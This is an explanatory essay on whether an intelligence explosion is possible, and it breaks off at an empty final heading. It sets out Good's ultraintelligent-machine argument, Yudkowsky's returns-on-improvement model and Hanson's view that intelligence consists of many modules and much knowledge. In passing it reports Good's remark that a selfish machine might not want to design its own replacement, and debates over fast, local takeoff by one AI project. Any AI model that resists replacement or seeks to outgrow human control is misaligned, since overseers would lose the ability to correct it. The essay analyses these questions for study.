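# Is intelligence separable from knowledge, and what would it mean for a machine to improve itself?

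## The argument that a machine could make itself more intelligent

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. The argument is that designing intelligent machines takes intelligence, so a machine with enough of it could take over the work, and each machine it designed would do the work better than the one before. Researchers have debated this since the 1960s, and much of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. If it is a *general capacity*, a single ability that improves performance on very many mental tasks regardless of what the system already knows, a machine might raise that capacity and get better at almost everything. But if "intelligence" is only a name for many separate skills and a great deal of knowledge, there may be no single thing to raise.

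### Good's argument

The classic statement of this argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

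Quotations of the passage often stop there, including the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. In the fuller text reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition affects whether people could stop inventing, but not the argument that an intelligence explosion would happen.

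With the unstated steps written in, the argument runs like this:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. One of those better machines is better than its own designer, and better in particular at designing machines.
5. The same goes for the machine after that, and the next, without the gains dwindling or each round taking much longer than the last.
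6. So machine intelligence rises quickly and goes far beyond the human level.

Good's paragraph contains the definition, the point about design and the conclusion, but it leaves the reader to supply the steps about later generations, on which the conclusion mostly depends. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing link as a "proportionality thesis", on which a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of what one can design. Good also compares the machine with "any man", whereas teams and whole industries build computers. A machine that beats every individual engineer may still fall well short of the industry that produced it, and then its best design might not be an improvement on itself.

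Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI and the best-known defender of the argument, recast the question about later generations as one about returns on investment. A machine does mental work to improve its own thinking and gains some extra ability to do such work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described this with a number from nuclear physics, *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In the first self-sustaining man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

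Yudkowsky sketched three cases for machine intelligence. In a "fizzle", *k* is well below 1. This would happen if *w* units of work produced only log(*w*) units of improvement. Putting the gain back in would yield log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any more. With a million units of work and base-ten logarithms, the result rises from 6 to about 6.000003. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth that everyone contributes to. In an "explosion", *k* is far above 1, and one system can improve itself a great deal before it needs anything from outside, such as a new chip factory. Yudkowsky defended the explosion but had no measured value of *k*. Measuring it would first require defining intelligence as a quantity.

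### Two words that carry the argument

"Intelligence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and Good used two of them. In the earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote of "latent intelligence". He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts". At many times the expense, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby and, for a small percentage more, one with that of "the baby Newton". Only then would they educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Latent intelligence is a general capacity, which the baby Newton has before knowing anything.

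Good's 1965 definition describes a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Such a machine has a complete set of skills and whatever knowledge those skills require, so intelligence in this sense is the total of both.

Each meaning of intelligence makes a different step of the argument easy. If intelligence is a total of skills, Good's machine can design machines by definition, but building it means first supplying everything that human engineers know how to do, which sounds like many years of work for an industry. If intelligence is a general capacity, a small team might conceivably build a machine that has plenty of it but knows nothing. That machine could not design anything yet, and someone would have to show that it would pick up the necessary knowledge quickly. An argument that combines the easy construction from the second meaning with the ready-made skill from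 the first omits the hard step, in which the machine learns to design. Good included this step in 1962, when he placed education between the baby Newton and the better machine, but he left it out of his famous paragraph of 1965.

The remaining meaning of intelligence is the power to achieve goals with all the tools one has. The economist Robin Hanson, whose long argument with Yudkowsky is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), proposed measuring an AI's growth by its "total capacity to do things, something like economic product". In 2008 Yudkowsky also defined the power of a mind by its results, as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possible futures or designs. A chemist with a laboratory is more intelligent by such a measure than the same chemist without one, and humanity has been growing more intelligent for thousands of years with much the same brains.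 Yet in the same debate Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, not about knowing them, which is general capacity again. The two statements can be consistent if the ability to learn causes the results, though Hanson disputes that it is the main cause.

"Itself" is just as ambiguous. A machine that improves itself may be improving its learning algorithm, its stored knowledge, a successor it designs, or the whole team and economy that builds it.

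Suppose a chess program has an opening book, which is a stored list of good moves for the start of the game, and a search method, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If the program plays against itself overnight and adds ten thousand lines to its book, it will win more games, but it will play no better once the game leaves the book, and it will learn no faster the next night. If it gets a better search method, one that drops hopeless lines early and so sees further ahead in the same time, it will play better in every position, including positions that nobody has ever reached. If it uses search to find new openings, it will also fill its book faster. The program becomes better at chess in both cases, but only the better search helps to produce further gains. Even then, the program is no better at inventing search methods, because that is programming, and the program only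 plays chess. The argument has to change what "itself" refers to in order to get from "it improves its chess" to "it improves its ability to improve".

*Knowledge*, or content, means the facts, skills and task-specific methods that a system has acquired, such as the lines in the chess program's opening book. *Architecture* means the general design of a mind or AI system, including its learning and reasoning algorithms, such as the program's search method. A *module* is a part that does one kind of mental work and combines with others to do a task; the book and the search are both modules of the chess program. The border between architecture and knowledge is not sharp. Yudkowsky counts the practice of looking for causes in the environment as architecture, but concedes that one could also call it a kind of knowledge.

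In *recursive self-improvement*, a system improves whatever does the improving, so each gain can help produce the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at a constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. A longer opening book doesn't make a system learn faster, but a machine that got better at designing its own architecture would speed up as it improved, like the labourer in the second case.

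It is hard to say what "itself" covers when the thing that improves is a successor or a group. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it grow larger instead. He added that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many. Hanson read "itself" most broadly and looked for teams that had improved the tools they used to improve their tools. His best example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers this way in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the few big ones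 Engelbart had. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

### Speed and locality

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a short time, but authors differ widely on what counts as short. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that people would regard as fast, but wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

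A *local takeoff* is one in which a single project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, outgrows everyone else. A takeoff can be fast without being local. Hanson estimated from earlier jumps in economic growth that the next one would take a few years at most and would leave the world economy doubling every week to month. He expected this growth to be shared across the economy. If copies of human brains running on computers could think twenty times faster than people, he argued, the whole economy would speed up, but no firm would gain on its rivals unless its copies were cheaper or better than theirs.

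A person can also expect a local takeoff to be fairly slow. When Yudkowsky allowed that it might take two years, Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

Both men agreed, in response to an audience member, that speed makes locality more likely if nothing else changes, but Hanson added that only relative speed matters. In an economy that doubles every month, output grows about four-thousandfold in a year, so a project that needs a year to make its great leap is slow compared with the economy around it.

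### Where the dispute was fought out

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

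In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was about locality, meaning whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson asked what the machine in the basement was supposed to be improving about itself. He compared intelligence to the "betterness" of New York City, which lies in thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which has a design and a function. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when twenty fewer people picked a side.

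Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Its model of takeoff is one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. If the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to its intelligence, intelligence grows linearly.

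One member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* objected that the easy gains Bostrom expected at the human level, such as buying more hardware or reading the whole internet, would already have been used to get a machine to that level. Another asked what unit of intelligence the equation uses. A computer that runs twice as fast could count as twice as smart, because it computes twice as many square roots, or as smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a few more days ahead. A series of computers, each twice as fast as the last, would show exponential growth on the first scale and linear growth on the second.

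### The questions on which the sides part

After the live debate Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. That issue breaks up into several questions, and a person can side with Yudkowsky on one and with Hanson on the next:

- Is there a general capacity beneath the many skills, or does the word "intelligence" only name their total?
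- How much of what a mind can do comes from its architecture, and how much from its knowledge? If knowledge matters most, could a machine with a better architecture acquire it quickly?
- Do large improvements in architecture remain for someone to find, or will progress come in many small pieces?
- Can a machine improve the part of itself that does the improving, and will the gains keep coming once it has made the easy ones?
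- Could one project keep its gains from leaking to its rivals for long enough to outgrow them all?

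## Hanson's view: intelligence is many skills and much knowledge

Hanson's answer to the first of these questions is that the word only names the total. In 2014, responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he defined intelligence as "an ability to do mental/calculation tasks, averaged over many tasks". An average of this kind is like a decathlete's points. The total is real and worth knowing, but the athlete can't train it directly, only the javelin, the hurdles and the other events. (A decathlete can also work on general fitness, which is roughly what Hanson's opponents think minds have.)

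Hanson, who was an AI researcher for nine years before he became an economist, has always found it plausible that machines will take over more and more mental tasks until they do nearly all of them better than people. But he rejects the idea that a machine could get there through one large improvement to its "intelligence", because he doesn't think a machine contains any such thing to improve.

### The module argument

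Hanson pictures both brains and computers as collections of modules. Evolution filled the human brain with well-honed ones, and programmers have spent some seventy years building up libraries of them. With the steps separated, his 2014 argument runs like this:

1. An intelligent system does well, on average, at a wide range of mental tasks.
2. Most mental tasks require many modules working together.
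3. So a system that does well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good modules.
4. Innovation is also a wide range of tasks, so a system that is much better at innovation needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
5. Improving one module helps only with the tasks that use it.
6. So there is "no one place to improve" intelligence, and raising it a lot takes a very large number of separate improvements.

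Hanson leaves the fifth step mostly implicit, but he gives a reason for it. A software module that works in one setting often fails in another, so programmers spend much of their time writing near-copies of old modules for slightly different purposes. The obvious remedy is to write more abstract modules that work in many settings, but this is usually hard.

An invented example shows how much that step matters. Suppose a system has 1,000 equally good modules, each task uses 20 of them, and the score on a task is the average quality of those 20. Doubling the quality of one module raises the score by 5% on the tasks that use it, but only one task in fifty does, so average performance rises by 0.1%. Doubling a module that every task used would raise average performance by 5%, which is fifty times as much but still far from an intelligence explosion.

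The sum comes out very differently if one of the modules builds or improves the others, as a general ability to learn would. Hanson answers that no such module exists, because to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". Learning a language by ear and learning to repair engines may indeed have little in common. But his opponents reject the premise that there is no general learning module, and without that premise his argument shows only that a mind lacking such a module has no single place to improve.

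Computing power is also an awkward case. A faster computer runs every module faster, so this one improvement helps a great many things, and Hanson thinks that most new software has had to wait for cheaper hardware. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his summary of his position after the Jane Street debate, he sets the advantages of silicon aside because every competing AI team has them. So his claim is that there is no one place in the *design* of a mind where an improvement would raise everything.

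Most of his evidence for this comes from outside the study of minds. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, he said that most of the value of tools comes from the many specific ones, and relatively little from the most general. He thought the same was true of what people learn at school and at work, what companies know, and the advantages some nations have over others. Innovation looks similar. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly from year to year since about 1800, and the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. Academic citations are distributed in much the same way in every field, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of them.

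The citation evidence is weak. Hanson concedes that mathematics seems to rest on a few very powerful results, yet its citations follow the same curve as those of other fields. Either mathematics depends less on a few results than it seems to, or citation counts don't show when a field depends mostly on a few ideas, in which case we can't use them to judge whether intelligence does either.

The evidence about tools is better, but it settles the question only if intelligence resembles other tools. Hanson acknowledged that someone might think researchers have found only small improvements because they haven't yet reached the "mother lode". He asked what reason anyone has to believe in one, and suspected that the belief often comes from admiring people like the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann was so impressive that people are tempted to credit him with five superior abilities instead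 of 100,000. That may explain the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

Hanson thinks an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, whereas Good had described a lizard's mind as a small amount of latent intelligence. In 2019 Hanson thought that AI researchers could not reproduce all of these behaviors even if they tried, so having as much hardware as an insect was not enough.

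Hanson has also argued that humans are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors, which would be surprising if people had a truly general capacity. The word "most" is hard to interpret without a list of all possible mental tasks, and people do manage algebra and chess. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted the point from Hanson's book, where it is one of fifteen in a single sentence. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited there gave a much weaker picture than his assertions did, and Muehlhauser agreed.

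### A theory of betterness

Hanson also made his objection as a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), in which somebody discovers a grand unified theory of "betterness". The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, this person starts a better business, wins elections or builds a better weapon, and soon owns or rules the world. In the parody, it is therefore very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

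Hanson considers the story silly because "better" is mostly a word for what people want, and there is little reason to expect a powerful discovery that corresponds to it. He argues that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in almost the same way, to mean mental betterness. An intelligent person, company or nation has many useful capabilities. Making one broadly smarter means improving a wide range of these capabilities, and theories that help with this are usually narrow.

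One reader objected in the comments that betterness and intelligence are quite different. A better cup of tea, a better car and a better girlfriend don't share any mechanism, the reader argued, so a "general theory of betterness" is just a string of words. But mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour could well exist, and improving them would improve performance in general. Hanson maintained that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness. He said such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

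The reader is right that the analogy doesn't prove anything. Tea and cars come from different materials and different factories, whereas a single brain does all of a person's mental tasks, with the same kinds of cells and the same blood supply. We would have to study brains to learn whether some mechanism in them limits performance on most of those tasks, and Hanson's reply only restates his position. The analogy is still useful as a warning that using one word for many abilities doesn't show that one thing produces them. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs some further reason.

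Hanson makes a concession in the post that is a bigger problem for his view than the comment. He writes that if a drug has left someone hardly able to think, removing the drug can suddenly improve a great many abilities. He treats this as a special case, the removal of an artificial handicap. But it means that many abilities can depend on a common condition, and the difference between a handicap and an ordinary limit isn't obvious. An engineer might well regard the size of the human skull as a handicap. Hanson could answer, as he did about silicon, that every AI team has already escaped that limit.

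Another reader pointed out that an explosion might not require a theory of intelligence. Evolution produced human brains without one. If a mind ran on a computer, its owners could add a batch of neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did. Hanson can accept most of this, since he already expects progress to consist of many small improvements. But he would doubt that an improvement found in mazes would help with much else.

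He ended the post by granting that a powerful general theory of intelligence could exist, but he wanted clearer signs of one before anyone took the fear especially seriously.

### Content before architecture

Hanson thinks capable minds owe their ability mainly to knowledge rather than to a master module. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he predicts that superintelligences will get their abilities mostly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only a little from better architecture.

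Hanson's main example was the work of AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko, a self-improving program, by the early 1980s. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been wasting his time on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form computers can reason with. In *I Heart Cyc* (2008), Hanson pointed out that Lenat had started Cyc because of what Eurisko taught him. Lenat had concluded that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought people would have to supply knowledge until a program knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck and made fun of researchers who kept "twiddling" with "empty AIR", meaning architecture, implementation and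 representation.

The idea is that the more one knows, the faster one can learn. A doctor learns more from a medical case report than a lawyer with equally good eyesight and memory does, because the doctor knows the terms and can tell which details are unusual.

If knowledge speeds up learning and learning adds knowledge, each increases the other, as distance and speed do in Yudkowsky's wheelbarrow example. So the importance of knowledge does not rule out accelerating growth, and Hanson doesn't claim that it does. He argues that a clever architecture alone won't take a small project far, because the project starts with hardly any of the world's knowledge.

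Yudkowsky replied that Cyc hardly knew anything. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings to see what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check a few simple sets of axioms, but Yudkowsky thought the rest of its knowledge was fake, because the entries had meaning only for people who could read the labels. Hanson called this a terrible test, since people would also be unable to converse if random strings replaced every word they spoke or heard.

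A reader of the post offered a better defence. Cryptographers can work out how long a coded message must be before it has only one possible reading, and a large enough set of statements might similarly have only one possible interpretation. If a program has only the statement that one unnamed thing is on another, that statement could describe a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa. Fewer animals fit as the program gains statements about the shape of the first thing's pupils, about eyes and about light.

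Even if the entries mean something, a program has to be able to use them. Another reader compared them to a dollar bill on an island where nobody has ever seen money. The reader noted that hundreds of books of Go problems can make a keen human player much stronger, yet in 2008 programmers with access to all of them still hadn't produced a program that played like a strong amateur. This is a serious reply to Lenat because it suggests that what counts as knowledge depends partly on the architecture that has to use it.

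Hanson answered that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Instead, AI systems learned from ordinary writing on a vast scale and largely ignored Cyc. This counts against Lenat's hand-made format more than against the importance of knowledge.

Hanson compared minds with cities to explain why architecture matters so little. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), he cited an estimate that the land in and around New York, equal in area to a square about 52 miles on a side, was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Its value comes mainly from how the city is organised, so anyone who could organise another such square equally well would make trillions. Yet nobody fears that a genius will work out a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. New York took shape around horses, cars and typewriters, and no one deeply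 understands why it works, though it's mostly because people got lots of details right. Hanson argued that the parts of a mind depend on each other as the citizens of a city do, so minds also improve best gradually, because nobody ever knows enough to redesign a whole mind.

This is a good argument against designing a mind from scratch in one burst of insight, but a weaker one against improving a mind by experiment. Nobody can copy New York overnight, move all the subway stations and compare the rents, but programmers can copy a piece of software, change it and test the result thousands of times.

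A reader of the 2014 post thought that reorganising existing parts could change a great deal quickly. Malcolm McLean used existing ships and trucks but treated the box, rather than the cargo inside it, as the unit of transport, and global trade reorganised around the shipping container. Hanson answered cases like this in the 2019 interview by saying that big insights usually need many small, matching ones before they work. Containers fit that description because they were of little use without suitable cranes, ships and ports.

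Hanson also relied on his own experience. In nine years of AI research he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and he says older researchers regard most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. But he left the field around 1994, when computers were far less powerful, and an architecture that needs a lot of computing power would not yet have outperformed the others.

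### Thinking and getting things done

Hanson's 2014 definition is about mental tasks, but to outgrow the world, an AI would also have to get things done. The philosopher Magnus Vinding therefore separates the cognitive abilities of an individual person or machine from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The disagreement is about how much of the second depends on the first.

Vinding finds it more plausible that individual thinking is one of many bottlenecks on technological progress than that it is by far the main one. If it were the main one, machines that surpass human thinking would remove it and growth would explode. But if it is one of many, the others, including manufacturing and energy, will remain, and growth will continue much as it has in recent decades. Human brains do not seem to have become significantly bigger or more advanced in the past 20,000 years, and some earlier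 groups may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average. Societies have become vastly more capable in that time, which Vinding attributes largely to tools and culture. He argues that if all the combustion engines and telephones had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people had reinvented them and put them back into use.

The history shows that tools and culture can add enormously to human power while brains stay much the same. But we can't learn from it what much better brains would add, because nobody has ever had them.

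If the module argument fails, Hanson can still use Vinding's distinction. Even if minds have a general capacity and one machine doubles its own, the machine may still need factories, materials and other people's inventions before it can do much with the gain. Vinding sees Hanson as only partly agreeing with him, though, because Hanson thinks AI will probably make the economy grow explosively.

### From 1998 to 2023

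Hanson made part of his objection in 1998, ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky, in a comment on the "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used that term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unknowable. Hanson doubted that self-improvement would keep producing gains. He argued that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the gains from more schooling eventually fall off. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers effectively smarter without accelerating Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, because the chips had become harder to design.

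This argument would apply even if intelligence were a single thing. But Hanson also rejected ranking minds on one line from goldfish to posthumans. He credited human success to general language ability combined with many powerful skills. He thought animals had the skills without the general ability to abstract and communicate, while computers had "general capabilities, but few useful skills". So in 1998 he already believed that generality was worth little without much specific skill. He made the case for content in the 2008 debate, parodied betterness in 2011, and gave the full module argument in 2014.

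In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he might change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The module argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because machines could acquire thousands of good modules quickly if enough people were building them.

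Hanson's position was much the same in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI Risk Again* he still rejected a local takeoff, in which a single small venture stumbles on one extremely potent innovation. He has also described technologies that "broadly improve abilities" as quite rare, much as he described very general theories in 2011. But his main reason for rejecting a local takeoff in 2023 was that ventures and innovations have always been small compared with the world economy, and a person could accept that without believing that minds are made of modules. He still expected enormous change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years.

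## The opposing view: a general capacity beneath knowledge

Hanson's module argument fails if one part of a mind builds or improves the others. Yudkowsky thinks human brains contain machinery that does this. It acquires knowledge of every kind and puts it to use, so a mind with better machinery would soon be better at almost everything, even if it started with less knowledge. In a 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had to show both that minds need content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". Hanson pointed out that the firm's employees were useful because they had learned particular jobs. Yudkowsky answered that the firm had first needed very smart people, and then taught them the jobs.

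### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered the chessboard towards winning positions while the world champion, Garry Kasparov, tried to stop it. The better an outcome has to be, the fewer possibilities qualify, so a stronger optimizer can hit a smaller target.

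"Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It also excludes bees, which can't work out how to build dams, and beavers, which can't work out how to build hives. A human engineer can look at hives and dams and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

Natural selection works across domains too, since it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems. But it needs millions of years for a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. That is why the definition includes efficiency. Suppose two programs each find a bridge design so good that only one random design in a million would equal it. One program tests about a million random designs. The other tests twenty, because it works out from each failure which designs aren't worth trying. The second program is far more intelligent by this definition, even though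 its design is no better.

Other AI researchers have defined intelligence in similar ways. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) starts from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes several more definitions. Lenat, who concluded from Eurisko that the bottleneck was content, wrote one of them with Edward Feigenbaum, defining intelligence as the ability to rapidly find an adequate solution in an immense search space.

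A person can accept the definition and still think that efficiency comes mostly from knowledge. The second bridge program might need only twenty tests because it has an excellent general method, or because someone has filled it with facts about bridges. Hanson's own definition, an average over many mental tasks, isn't very different. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what causes the efficiency, and Yudkowsky more or less agrees that no definition can settle that. He treats his definition as part of his theory, and is content with "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains" when asking whether an explosion will happen.

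### Why people overlook the machinery

Yudkowsky argues that people doubt the importance of brain algorithms because they can't observe them. A person knows that she has learned about gravity, and can see that this helps her design a bridge. But she doesn't know how her visual cortex turns light into the bridge she sees, how well her hippocampus stores memories, or what difference a slightly better hippocampus would make. She therefore gives the credit to her knowledge, which is the only part she can observe.

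She also can't learn much by comparing herself with other people, because their brain machinery is nearly the same as hers. Yudkowsky argues this from genetics. If a complex piece of machinery needs ten independently inherited genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. The machinery then rarely works, so selection can't do much to favour it. Complex machinery has to evolve piece by piece, with each piece becoming nearly universal before the next can depend on it. So when people look for reasons why one person outperforms another, they mostly find differences in what the two have learned. Someone who had only seen cars with the same engine might similarly conclude that driving skill makes cars fast.

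Yudkowsky's other evidence is the failure of programs like Cyc, into which people typed knowledge by hand. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, he argued that without the hidden algorithms, a program given even a huge amount of such knowledge was only "a tape recorder playing back human words". He compared it to a chimpanzee that has learned to hold up signs for "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" in the right order without learning that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can, so AI researchers had no reason to match the chimpanzee's abilities first.

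The failure of typed-in knowledge is good evidence that a mind needs machinery to use what it knows, but much weaker evidence that better machinery would help a great deal. A car without an engine doesn't move, but a better engine wouldn't necessarily get anyone through city traffic much faster. Machinery also does very little without knowledge, as newborn babies show.

Yudkowsky also argued that the machinery can't be very complicated. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of data, he said in 2011, of which at least 90% is probably junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body. He thought the brain a simpler artefact than the operating system Windows Vista, though a much better one. His guess was that people needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and certainly not a thousand.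 (*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a blog post that criticises these remarks, has him claiming that the brain probably does involve a thousand insights. In the published transcript he says that this is what we can't say.)

The size of the genome limits how much machinery can be built into a brain, but not what the brain learns afterwards, so a small genome fits Hanson's view that most of an adult mind is content. A short description can also be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach the one in the genome.

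### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky says that to see what happens when the brain's machinery changes, one basically has to look at a chimpanzee. By his figures, humans and chimpanzees diverged only about five million years ago and share about 95% of their DNA. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both. Human brains are about three times the size expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times the expected size. Neither difference is a factor of a hundred or a thousand, yet only humans build science and industry.

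Chimpanzees have knowledge of their own. They can use a branch to draw ants out of an anthill, a skill most people lack. But there is no branch of science in which they do better than people because they have learned more relevant things. Brain size doesn't seem to explain the gap either. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. Yudkowsky adds that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in better algorithms. In the debate he compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't get you 90% of the way to reaching him.

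In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson attributes the difference to culture. He argues that human language made culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until it passes a threshold, after which it keeps accumulating, and chimpanzees have too little to reach that threshold. Hanson thinks this explains why humans dominate without assuming a big advantage in brain architecture.

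A simple invented model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation of a species invents ten useful tricks and also keeps a fraction *p* of the tricks that the previous generation knew. The number of tricks settles at

10 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50%, the species ends up with 20 tricks. At 90% it has 100, and at 99% it has 1,000. If nothing is ever lost, the number grows without limit. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% gives the species ten times as many tricks, although nobody has become any better at inventing them. An observer who compared only the final results would greatly overestimate the difference between the individuals.

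But *p* depends on brains too. An animal that can follow a long demonstration, learn words and work out its teacher's aims has better machinery for learning, which helps it learn whatever the teacher teaches. Hanson allowed for this in the debate. He said that some "architectural thing" may have enabled humans to have culture, and that it was powerful, but he asked how many more such things there are. On both accounts, a fairly modest change in brains could have had an enormous effect. The accounts differ on whether the change improved thinking in general or mainly the sharing of what others had thought, and on whether anything similar remains to be found.

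If apes only lacked access to a rich culture, an ape that grew up among people should have achieved a great deal. Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) who learned to communicate as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. That was remarkable, but Kanzi did not go on to do science, so exposure to human culture wasn't sufficient, at least for this one ape. Kanzi could still have lacked a specific gift for language rather than a general capacity, and that would be enough for Hanson's account.

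Hanson offered another explanation for why chimpanzees have no place in human society. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. A chimpanzee might do a task for a couple of hours and then, some time in the next week, smash everything. This could well explain why chimpanzees don't work in warehouses, but not why they don't do science, since dogs and horses take orders and don't do science either. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson replied only that many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence.

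Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. He imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. But brains grew over human evolution, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is a good argument that more thinking was useful, but it doesn't show what kind of thinking was useful, because a larger brain would also have been worth more to an animal with more culture to learn.

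Hanson argues from population history that whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the land could support grow faster, rather than raising it immediately, and that farming and industry did the same. He infers that each change was mainly a better way to spread innovations. The pattern fits his view, but a species of excellent general learners that started out knowing very little would also have needed time before its ability increased its population.

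### Card puzzles and the invention of science

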